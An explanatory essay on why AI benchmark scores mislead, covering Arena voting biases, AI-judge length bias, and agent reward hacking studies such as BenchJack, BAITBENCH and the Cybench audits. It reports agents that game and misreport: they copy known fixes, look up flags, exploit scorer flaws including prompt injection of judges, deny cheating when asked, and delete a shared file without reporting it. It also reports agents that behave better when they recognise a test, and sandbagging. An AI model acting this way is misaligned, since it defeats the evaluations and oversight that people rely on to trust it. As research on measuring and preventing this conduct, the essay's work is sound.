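But fresh votes correct only for luck. If one variant wins because it uses more bold text and praises its users, new voters will keep preferring it. Arena said that helping developers find their best models was a good thing, which is true as long as those models are better at more than pleasing voters.

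The two sides also disagreed about data. Companies could train on the requests that users typed into Arena, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge.

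### The two Mavericks

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the new models. The downloadable version was different. Arena's operators said, in a statement reproduced by Willison, that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference".

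Arena's operators published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. According to The Decoder, they show long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the version that Meta had released. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that this version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experimental version also dropped in the ranking when Arena corrected for tone and emoji.

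It is debatable whether Meta cheated. The announcement called the model experimental, but Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected from developers, and promised to update its policies. The rating was a fair record of how voters responded to that version, but it was misleading because readers would naturally take it as evidence about the model they could use.

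### When the judge is a model

Human votes take time to collect, so developers often ask a strong language model to compare answers instead. In 2024, researchers wrote a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question, and it won most of its comparisons on popular automatic tests. A human reader would have rejected the answer at once, but its wording exploited the way the tests presented answers to the judge.

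Like human voters, AI judges preferred longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) describes a correction for one of the best-known automatic tests, in which a judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choices from the difference in length and other factors, then used it to estimate what the judge would have chosen if the answers had been equally long. This made it harder to raise a score by padding answers, and the test's correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

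The higher correlation shows that the judge's ranking had moved closer to that of human voters, who were also rewarding length at the time. It isn't evidence that the judge had become better at recognising correct answers. Correcting for length also doesn't deal with answers that manipulate the judge directly. Testers have to address those by changing how they present answers to the judge or by checking the answers in some other way.

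The choice of baseline model also affects the ranking. If the baseline loses to almost every model, or beats almost every model, most models get nearly the same score. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares rankings made with different baselines and recommends middling ones. With twelve of the baselines it lists, the AI judge ordered 95–98% of model pairs the same way as when it compared every model with every other. But its order matched that of Arena's human voters for only about 71–77% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. For these baselines, most of the disagreement with people must therefore come from the judge's preferences rather than the choice of baseline.

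Human voters are not always more reliable than AI judges. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), both human and AI judges rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. When judges rated qualities such as accuracy separately instead of giving one overall verdict, the AI judges became significantly better, particularly at assessing factual accuracy, but the ratings from crowdsourced human judges did not improve significantly.

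## What happens when AI agents exploit the test itself?

A chatbot can influence an AI judge only through the text of its answer. An agent, meaning a model that works over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser, may also find an existing copy of the answer, alter the scoring software's input, or take advantage of gaps in the software's checks. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how a test computes it instead of doing the task.

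### Task, workspace and scorer

An agent benchmark has three main parts. The task is what the agent must achieve. The workspace is the computer environment where the agent works, usually a container, which is a sealed-off section of a larger machine. The scorer is the software or AI judge that checks the result. In SWE-bench, for example, the task is a software repair, the workspace holds the project's code, and the scorer runs hidden tests.

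Agent benchmarks are harder to protect than school exams, because an agent needs to edit files and run programs to do its work. If the answers or the scorer are on the same machine, the agent may be able to read the answers or change its own score.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by finding the original fix in the project's version history and copying it.

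If the copied answers counted as failures, the score would be about 61%. That is a minimum, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without copying. It solved about 77% of the other tasks. If the copied tasks were about as hard, it would have scored about the same overall without copying, so copying may have added only four or five points.

### The BenchJack audit

Wang and colleagues examined past cases of reward hacking and sorted the flaws behind them into eight classes:

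| Flaw | What goes wrong | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment | Alter the scoring |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Find the answer |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as a program | Alter the scoring |
| Prompt injection | An AI judge can mistake part of the answer for instructions | Alter the scoring |
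| Weak text matching | The scorer accepts any answer that contains the expected words | Satisfy the scorer |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scorer checks something easier than the task | Satisfy the scorer |
| Trusting unreliable output | The scorer reads results that the agent could have written | Alter the scoring |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | Exploit the other flaws more easily |

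They then built BenchJack, an AI system that searches benchmarks for these flaws. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps every point where the agent's work reaches the scorer.
2. It looks for each class of flaw and records which tasks are affected.
3. It writes a program that takes the test by the official procedure and tries to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. The program may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

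In May 2026, the team reported that BenchJack had found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks, which together contain more than 8,600 tasks. On nine of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, BenchJack's programs achieved near-perfect scores without solving a single task. The tasks in the tenth, AgentBench, vary too much for one exploit to cover them all, but BenchJack's exploit still worked on every task in the database section.

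The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is. Most flaws affected either one task or all of them, so a single flaw in the shared scoring system could matter more than dozens in individual tasks. Poor isolation was less common than some other flaws, but it tended to expose every task.

The audit's near-perfect scores show that it is possible to exploit these benchmarks. They don't show that models usually do so, or that any model on a public leaderboard got its score this way. BenchJack had instructions to look for flaws and could study each benchmark's code beforehand, whereas a model taking the test has instructions to do the task and would have to discover a flaw while working on it.

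### A checklist and repairs

Wang and colleagues also turned their findings into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers. Like the earlier Agentic Benchmark Checklist, it requires somebody to inspect each benchmark, which is why they automated the search. The questions fall into seven groups:

| Group | Questions | Example of what makers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 6 | Run the scorer outside the agent's container |
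| Input handling | 4 | Check that the agent's output has the expected form before processing it |
| AI judges | 5 | Mark clearly where the agent's answer begins and ends |
| Scoring | 5 | Count crashed tasks as failures |
| Scoring logic | 3 | Confirm that an agent giving empty answers scores zero on every task |
| Permissions | 5 | Block internet access unless the task needs it |
| Attack tests | 2 | Try to break the whole process before release |

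Some of these precautions also prevent honest mistakes. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and crashes on the other 20. Its score should be 60%, but a scorer that leaves out crashed tasks will report 60 out of 80, or 75%.

The team next had a coding agent repair the benchmarks. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. Only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had already retired over leaked answers and faulty tests, were still highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues concluded that small changes to the code can't fix a benchmark that runs the agent and the scorer in the same environment.

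The other four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, had safer designs. Three rounds of searching for flaws and fixing them reduced the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% (somewhat less for AgentBench) to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

A result of zero means that BenchJack found no more exploits, but some may remain. The attacker and the repairer were both built on Anthropic's Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws. Closing these loopholes also doesn't correct faulty tasks such as those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Pro.

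### What agents did in BAITBENCH

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in three data-analysis tasks to measure how often models take one they don't need. In each task, an agent received a table of artificial data and had to write a program that makes predictions. The agent could score its program on a public test as often as it liked. The researchers then scored the final program on hidden data with the shortcut removed.

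One task works like predicting how much shop customers will spend. Each customer appears four times in the training data and once in the public test. Spending depends partly on measured features, such as age, and partly on the customer's habits. A program can learn the effect of the features or just average the customer's four known amounts.

In this task, the features account for 40% of the variation in the answers, the individual customer for 40%, and chance for 20%. A program that uses only the features leaves at least 60% of the variation unexplained. A shortcut that averages four noisy answers from the same customer leaves about 25%, which is the 20% due to chance plus another 5% from the noise remaining in the average. The shortcut therefore looks much better on the public test, but it is useless on the hidden data, where every customer is new.

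In another task, each test row had four near-copies in the training data with the same answer. In the remaining task, the answers were coin flips, so an agent could consistently beat 50% only by fitting its program to the answers in the public test.

Seven agents each attempted 180 runs. In half of them, the instructions included a warning not to rely on leakage, duplicated data or other shortcuts. AI judges classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking:

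| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| All seven | 60.2% | 54.0% |

Kimi K2.5's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. The type of task affected the rate even more than the model did. The rate was 82.5% with repeated customers, 72.5% with near-copies, and 16.3% with coin flips.

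The 57.1% figure depends on a broad definition of reward hacking. The judges were told to count solutions that came from "ordinary optimization" if they did well on the public test and failed on the hidden data. Without the warning, no rule prohibited using a customer's past spending, and a shop that wanted predictions about its existing customers would want the program to use it. The runs without the warning show that agents often produce misleading scores, but not that they knowingly broke a rule. The 54.0% rate with the warning is better evidence of disobedience, because the warning named these shortcuts.

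Prasad and colleagues also had a model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges classed as reward hacking. In 43% of those runs, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful method. In another 17%, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted the solution anyway. In most of the rest, the agent mentioned only a general concern about whether the results would hold on new data.

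### Looking up the answers to security tasks

Agents in BAITBENCH had to discover the shortcut in the data, but in many security tests they can look for a published solution. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a collection of hacking contests. In each task, the agent has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a secret piece of text called a flag. The scorer checks only the flag, so an agent that finds it in an online solution also passes.

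Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average when they had no instructions about cheating, but solved only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. This means 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some agents searched the web for solutions, and others looked for the flag in the files that ran the test. All but one of the models cheated at least once, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

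These models had a web search tool and no rule against using it to find solutions. Many cases Kouremetis counts as cheating were therefore not dishonest, although they still make the score useless as a measure of hacking skill. The 26.1% is also a minimum, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task itself.

Earlier audits of Cybench found much less cheating. One found it in 3.4% of successful runs, and the US standards agency found it in 0.3% of its logs. Kouremetis points out that counting only successful runs misses failed attempts to cheat. Both the 3.4% and 37.1% figures count only successful runs, so the gap between them more likely comes from differences in the models, their tools and the auditors' definitions.

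### Why did warnings work better in one study?

Kouremetis repeated the tasks with two warnings. The milder one told the models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search for solutions. The severe one listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure. Models cheated or tried to cheat in 33.0% of runs without a warning and 8.5% of runs with the severe one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning.

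In BAITBENCH, the warning reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 points, about a tenth of the original rate, compared with a reduction of three quarters in the security study. The choice of models probably isn't the main reason for the difference, because the security study also tested six of the seven BAITBENCH models.

A more likely reason is that the warnings required different things. An agent can easily tell whether it is searching for a published solution, and it can stop. To obey the BAITBENCH warning, it had to work out whether an improvement came from a flaw in the data, which it couldn't do without noticing the repeated customers, and then give up the higher score.

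The same team's small pilot study supports this explanation. It used PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train a small language model to do well on a test. The standard instructions prohibit specific actions, such as training on the test questions. The agent cheated in none of the four runs with these rules, but in four of five runs after the researchers removed four of the rules. The runs also differed in length and other ways, so this is only a hint that clear prohibitions help.

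Agents in BAITBENCH did not always disobey out of ignorance. The researchers compared matching runs in which an agent took the shortcut both with and without the warning. The warning raised the share of runs in which the agent openly questioned the method's validity from 9.7% to 26.5%, but the agent still submitted the solution.

The studies differed in other ways. The security warning threatened automatic failure, while the BAITBENCH warning said only that an invalid improvement wouldn't count as a success. The security study counted attempts to cheat, while BAITBENCH counted final solutions. Neither study tested how much each difference mattered.

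In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants exploits in ordinary command-line tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a judge's opinion. Efroni also varies how much the instructions reveal about an exploit, which can test whether a warning prevents only the tricks it describes or also those its writer didn't anticipate.

### Who decides what counts as cheating?

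Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the records of the BAITBENCH runs and agreed on 93.6% of them. Both belong to model families that were also being tested, so the researchers added a judge from another family, GLM-5.2. It classed 59.5% of runs as reward hacking, close to the original 57.1%. The result therefore doesn't depend much on which model is the judge. But all three used the same broad definition of reward hacking, so they could agree and still be wrong.

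Agreement was less impressive on the coin-flip task. One judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%. They agreed on 86% of runs, but two judges labeling runs at random at those rates would agree on about 72%, mostly because both would usually answer "no".

Each AI judge matched the human verdict in 19 of 25 usable cases, or 76%. Most of these cases were deliberately difficult, so the judges were probably more accurate on typical runs, but 25 cases are too few to estimate by how much.

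Some kinds of cheating are easier to detect. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers. It compared three ways to catch this, which were an AI judge, hidden tests and software that detects changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. Efroni warns that both human and AI judges can be unreliable. Both claims can be true, because rewriting a test file is obviously cheating, while using a customer's past spending is open to argument.

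People also disagree about whether cheating requires intent. NIST (2025) argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

Judging whether a model is trustworthy also requires knowing whether it understood what it was doing. The testing organisation METR found some evidence that models did. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when asked. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces the written reasoning of an OpenAI model during training. The model noticed that the tests checked only whether its program reported success, and wrote "Let's hack" as it decided to skip the real work.

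Asking a model whether it cheated on a test is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the institute looked for cheating in its own capability tests and found it in all of them. Every model it checked attempted to cheat, and the models did not reliably report it. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in one set of security tests, most of the five models wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents have also sometimes acted outside their test environments.

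Readers can't tell from a headline like "Every model cheated" how often each model did so. A model that cheats in 1% of runs has about a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 runs. Comparing models requires measuring how often each one cheats on the same tasks.

### The newest models

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of test results from the AI safety company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

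The rates for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models below come from Gray Swan's tracker. Those for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash comes from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
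|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. The gap between about 1% and more than 50% is too large to be an accident of scoring, but the averages don't show how each model's cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same 4% rate as one that cheated 4% of the time in all of them, though the first would be much easier to guard against.

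Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than exploiting a scorer as cheating. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. That is bad behaviour in an office assistant, but it doesn't show how often the same agent would copy an answer or tamper with a scorer on a benchmark. Gray Swan's rates therefore can't be compared directly with the 57.1% in BAITBENCH or the 37.1% in the security study, which also tested older models.

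*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes results from an unfinished benchmark of planted temptations. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%, compared with 4.1% for both on Gray Swan's test.

### Are planted temptations like ordinary tests?

Deliberately planting a shortcut in a test makes cheating easier to detect, because the researchers know what the shortcut is and how removing it changes the score. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game*, which studies long and realistic programming tasks, finds that models' rates of bad behaviour appear to be correlated across tasks. A model that often exploits planted shortcuts in one test may therefore be more likely to misbehave in others.

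But a test full of easy shortcuts can exaggerate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Before they built BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues ran five agents on an existing research project called autoresearch, in which agents try to improve how a small language model learns. The researchers saw no cheating. They saw no clear cheating even after they told agents that a funding demonstration depended on the results and set targets the agents could not reach. They turned to smaller artificial tasks partly because open-ended research gave agents endless legitimate changes to try.

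How often agents cheat also depends on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 34% when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore poorly predict how the same model behaves in a team.

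A model that recognises a planted temptation can also look more honest than it is. On one such task, peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 may also recognise some tests without being told, in which case those tests would understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

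To check this, peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary Terminal-Bench 4.0 programming task with known scoring flaws. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the scorer measured, and tailored its solution to the test data. However, peralice used only one task, had raised the target score to make it hard to reach honestly, and calls the research "very tentative".

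## Which design rules make scores reflect the intended ability?

Most benchmark repairs close one loophole at a time. Twin sentences defeat a program that always picks the nearest noun, style corrections reduce the reward for long answers, and a scorer on a separate machine is harder for an agent to alter. Some researchers have tried to write more general rules for designing contests and benchmarks, but they have seldom tested those rules as carefully as they test models.

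### Prizes with a fixed goal

In 1994 Shieber proposed replacing behavioural contests with occasional Nobel-style prizes for discoveries. A discovery could win even if it gave a program no advantage in that year's conversation contest. Researchers from the relevant technical fields would verify each result, and eminent people from a wider range of fields would then choose the winner, so that the choice didn't just reflect the conventional wisdom in AI. Weintraub's whimsical program would not have won a prize, because it added nothing to what was known about language.

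Shieber's model for prizes that set a task in advance was Kremer's prize for human-powered flight. Nobody was building human-powered aircraft in 1959, but scientists already understood the aerodynamics, physiology and materials involved. By the time MacCready's team won, several rivals were also flying substantial distances. Specialists in the field ran the prize, and they paid only after a certified judge had watched a complete flight. Shieber contrasted it with a prize from the Paris newspaper *La Justice* for a non-stop human-powered flight to Versailles and back, which nobody ever won. When the newspaper offered it, a flight one metre long and ten centimetres high was enough to win a different prize.

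Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* summarises five principles for AI competitions that Shieber published in 2016. The last two columns of the table below apply these principles to the kinds of trick that won the Loebner Prize.

| Principle | What it requires | What it helps prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional awards | No winner without a worthy entry | Yearly refinements of the same trick | Entrants may lose interest during long gaps |
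| Flexible judging | Judges apply the spirit of the rules | Winning through a loophole | Judges can favour the entrants they like |
| Transparent results | The public can inspect and repeat the result | Staged demonstrations | Companies with secret systems may stay away |
| Absolute criteria | The winner must reach a set standard | Rewarding the best of a weak field | A trick may reach the standard |
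| Reasonable goal | The task is beyond current systems, but not impossibly so | Contests that only tricks can win | Organisers may misjudge the difficulty |

Loebner insisted on a winner every year, which broke the rules that awards be occasional and criteria absolute. Flexible judging would have let the committee refuse Weintraub the prize, but it would also have made the contest less predictable, and Loebner thought predictability was the main reason people would enter.

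Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Shieber wanted awards to go only to systems that other researchers could obtain and replicate. Such transparency is harder to demand now, because the rule would exclude the strongest current models, whose developers don't release them for download.

A reasonable goal for a prize can become too easy within a few years. Shieber concluded in 2016 that no prize for general AI could satisfy all five principles in the short term, because the full Turing test was still much too hard. Models have since passed five-minute and fifteen-minute versions of it, so a prize for those would now be too easy.

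There is little evidence about how well such rules work. Kremer's prize is a single success that Shieber picked out afterwards. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reviewed studies of prizes and found relatively little published work on large prizes with criteria set in advance.

### Can experts judge better?

A committee of experts can recognise a trick that a scoring rule would miss, but experts have biases. Murray Campbell, an IBM researcher who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, wanted computers to score tests of machine intelligence so that the tests would not depend on human intelligence "with all its cognitive biases". Other researchers at the 2015 workshop where his team's idea came up preferred a set of different contests. In *Beyond the Turing Test*, Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) argued that no single test could measure intelligence definitively.

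Studies of exam marking support Campbell's worry. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a paper about exams that language models conduct by chat, collects several. In 1912 and 1913, teachers gave identical exam papers marks that differed by dozens of points. In a British clinical exam for doctors, the examiner's strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. In a study of 28 people who marked computing work with the same guide, agreement was close to zero, and individuals marked inconsistently when given the same work again.

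Adding judges reduces random errors but not biases the judges share. If one examiner's mark is typically off by 10 points in a random direction, the average of nine independent marks is typically off by about 10/√9 ≈ 3.3 points. But if all nine examiners give five extra points for confident writing, the average is still five points too high. Entrants can also learn what a committee likes, just as Hutchens learned what Loebner judges asked. Expert judgement is therefore most useful for achievements that no scoring rule anticipated, and it needs judges with different tastes.

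### The review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark makers have to write rules that work for thousands of answers, and Bean and colleagues investigated how carefully they do it. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and found 2,189 that seemed to cover benchmarks of language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445. The experts then answered a standard set of questions about each paper, such as how the test questions were chosen and what was concluded from the scores.

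Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability their benchmark was supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about 39% relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53.4% offered any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended ability.

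The reviewers made eight recommendations:

| Recommendation | Example | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Say what "reasoning" includes and excludes | A score that readers can interpret as they like |
| Measure only that ability | Test separately whether models can produce the required format | Marking down a model for bad formatting |
| Choose representative questions | Sample from the whole range of possible tasks | Success on an unusually easy corner of the subject |
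| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Compare results on the old and new versions | Inheriting an old test's faults |
| Prepare for contamination | Hold back some of the questions | Rewarding memorised answers |
| Use statistics | Report the margin of error | Treating luck as progress |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether failures have an unrelated cause | Blaming a missing ability for a fault in the test |
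| Justify the test's validity | Explain why the tasks represent the ability | Claims that go beyond the evidence |

Choosing representative questions is hard. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark that reuses those questions is a poor test of how a model handles large numbers, even if the questions are excellent and nobody has leaked them.

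The reviewers also applied their recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They praised its new, varied questions and its comparison of models over several runs, but would have added hidden questions, reworded versions and an error analysis. They judged it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though they thought its makers should have explained more clearly how such problems relate to logical reasoning.

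The review shows how often authors report good practice, but it doesn't show that following the recommendations makes benchmark scores more accurate. Mathematics justifies the use of statistics, which hardly needs an experiment to support it. The new problems in GSM1k showed why hidden questions matter. The evidence for revising old tests is weaker. Gevers and Daelemans compared four commonsense tests with their revised versions and found that the revisions were no better at predicting how models did on other tasks.

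Some of the reviewers' questions also required judgement. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review covered only conference papers, so it left out many tests that companies publish themselves. A checklist is also easy to satisfy on paper, since authors can nearly always write a paragraph justifying their test's validity.

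### Testing the claim that a model reasons

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim and ask what evidence it needs. Their framework separates what testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook exercises, from abstract abilities such as reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 olympiad mathematics problems, and its developer announces that it can reason. Content validity is the degree to which a test covers everything the claim is about. Olympiad problems cover proof and calculation, but they don't require a model to weigh conflicting testimony or notice that a plan depends on a shop being open on Sunday. The evidence so far therefore supports only a claim about competition mathematics.

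The developer could add stronger evidence by comparing the scores with other measures of performance. Criterion validity is how well a score agrees with an accepted standard. Predictive validity, which Salaudeen and colleagues treat as a form of criterion validity, is how well a score predicts later results. In this invented example, experts provide the standard by marking four models' answers to new logic puzzles in the same week as the olympiad test. A company provides the later results six months afterwards by counting how many of each model's business analyses were sound.

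| Model | Olympiad problems | Logic puzzles, same week | Sound analyses, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 52% |
| B | 75% | 72% | 61% |
| C | 60% | 65% | 49% |
| D | 45% | 50% | 58% |

The olympiad scores rank the models in the same order as the puzzles do, but their rank correlation with the business analyses is zero. A buyer could conclude that model A is the best of the four at formal puzzles, but would have no reason from these scores to choose it for analysis. With only four models, even the perfect agreement could be luck, since two random rankings of four match one time in 24.

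Agreement between two tests can also come from a shared flaw. If the olympiad markers and the puzzle markers both reward long answers, a wordy model will do well on both. Testers can look for this by checking discriminant validity, the requirement that a score not track tests of unrelated abilities too closely. If the reasoning score rises and falls with a test of essay length, its agreement with the puzzle score is weaker evidence that it reflects reasoning. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this kind of check to 56 benchmarks.

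The framework requires additional data. Testing predictive validity also means waiting for later outcomes, and by then the company may have replaced the model. The framework has no means of enforcement either, so a developer can make the careful claim in a technical report and the bold one in an advertisement.

Regulation gives developers a reason to lower their models' scores on purpose. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, point out that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Developers of those models have more obligations. Researchers have shown that developers can make a model underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. Most design rules protect against scores that are too high, and some of them wouldn't prevent sandbagging. For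 example, hiding the questions doesn't stop a model from doing badly on any question that looks like a test of dangerous knowledge.

### Secret questions and outside checks

A developer can't train a model on questions that nobody outside the test has seen. In the General Video Game Playing Competition, which Cohn describes, each program has to play ten new games known only to the organisers, so exploiting the quirks of one familiar game helps little. Other benchmarks renew their questions. LiveCodeBench records the date of each programming problem it collects, so testers can limit a test to problems that appeared after a model's training ended.

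New questions cost money to write, and like the new ImageNet photographs, they may differ in difficulty from the old ones. Testers can account for any difference in difficulty by giving the new questions to older models too, if those models are still available.

Keeping a benchmark private makes its other faults harder to find. OpenAI could read the tasks and tests in SWE-bench Verified, which is how it discovered that some tests required function names the tasks never stated. Outsiders can't do that with a company's private benchmark. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), against 68.5% for the previous model. The announcement didn't describe what was in the test or how anyone had checked it, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Readers can't tell whether the questions are any good, even if they have never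 leaked.

Secret questions don't always stay secret, either. To test a model that runs on a company's own computers, testers have to send it the questions, and the company could keep a copy. Developers can also learn about a hidden test from its scores alone, like the test-taker who submitted 1,000 sheets of random answers. Organisers can limit this by allowing only a few submissions.

A sensible compromise is to publish a sample of the questions, keep the rest private, and let an independent reviewer inspect everything. If one model then scores 90% on the public questions and 75% on the hidden ones, while other models score about the same on both, its developer has probably trained on the public questions or tuned the model to them. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult. Organisers can also publish the hidden questions after retiring them, so that outsiders can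 find mistakes in them, though by then people will have relied on the scores.

Publishing partial-input baselines next to the ordinary scores takes little work and requires less trust in the test's maker. But a maker who wants the test to look good can use a weak baseline that finds no clues. A stronger rule would require a system trained on the test's own patterns, like the one Brown and colleagues used to expose shortcuts in VSI-Bench.

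### Finding the bad questions

Agent benchmarks have more parts that can go wrong. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist (Yuxuan Zhu and others, 2025) sets two main requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the intended ability, and the scorer should report success only if the agent has completed the task. It also covers what benchmark makers should disclose.

Zhu and his colleagues illustrated their checklist with examples such as τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks involve requests the agent should refuse, so the correct result is an unchanged booking. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. When Zhu and his colleagues applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. This is better evidence than most checklists have, but it comes from one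 benchmark, and they were applying their own checklist. BenchJack's later searches found exploits in many well-known benchmarks, which suggests that a careful reading of a benchmark needs an actual attack to back it up.

Other researchers use models' answers to find faulty questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a method that uses statistics to flag questions that unusually many models get wrong. A language model then suggests what might be wrong with each question, and a person decides whether it is faulty. In one benchmark, the scorer rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" where the official answer was "$5". Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real faults. After researchers revised one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

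The 84% doesn't show how many faults the method misses. If a test has 100 faulty questions and the method flags 50 questions, about 42 of those 50 will be faulty, and the other 58 faulty questions will go undetected. The method is also better at finding wrong answer keys, which make good models fail, than giveaway words, which help models succeed and so just make a question look easy.

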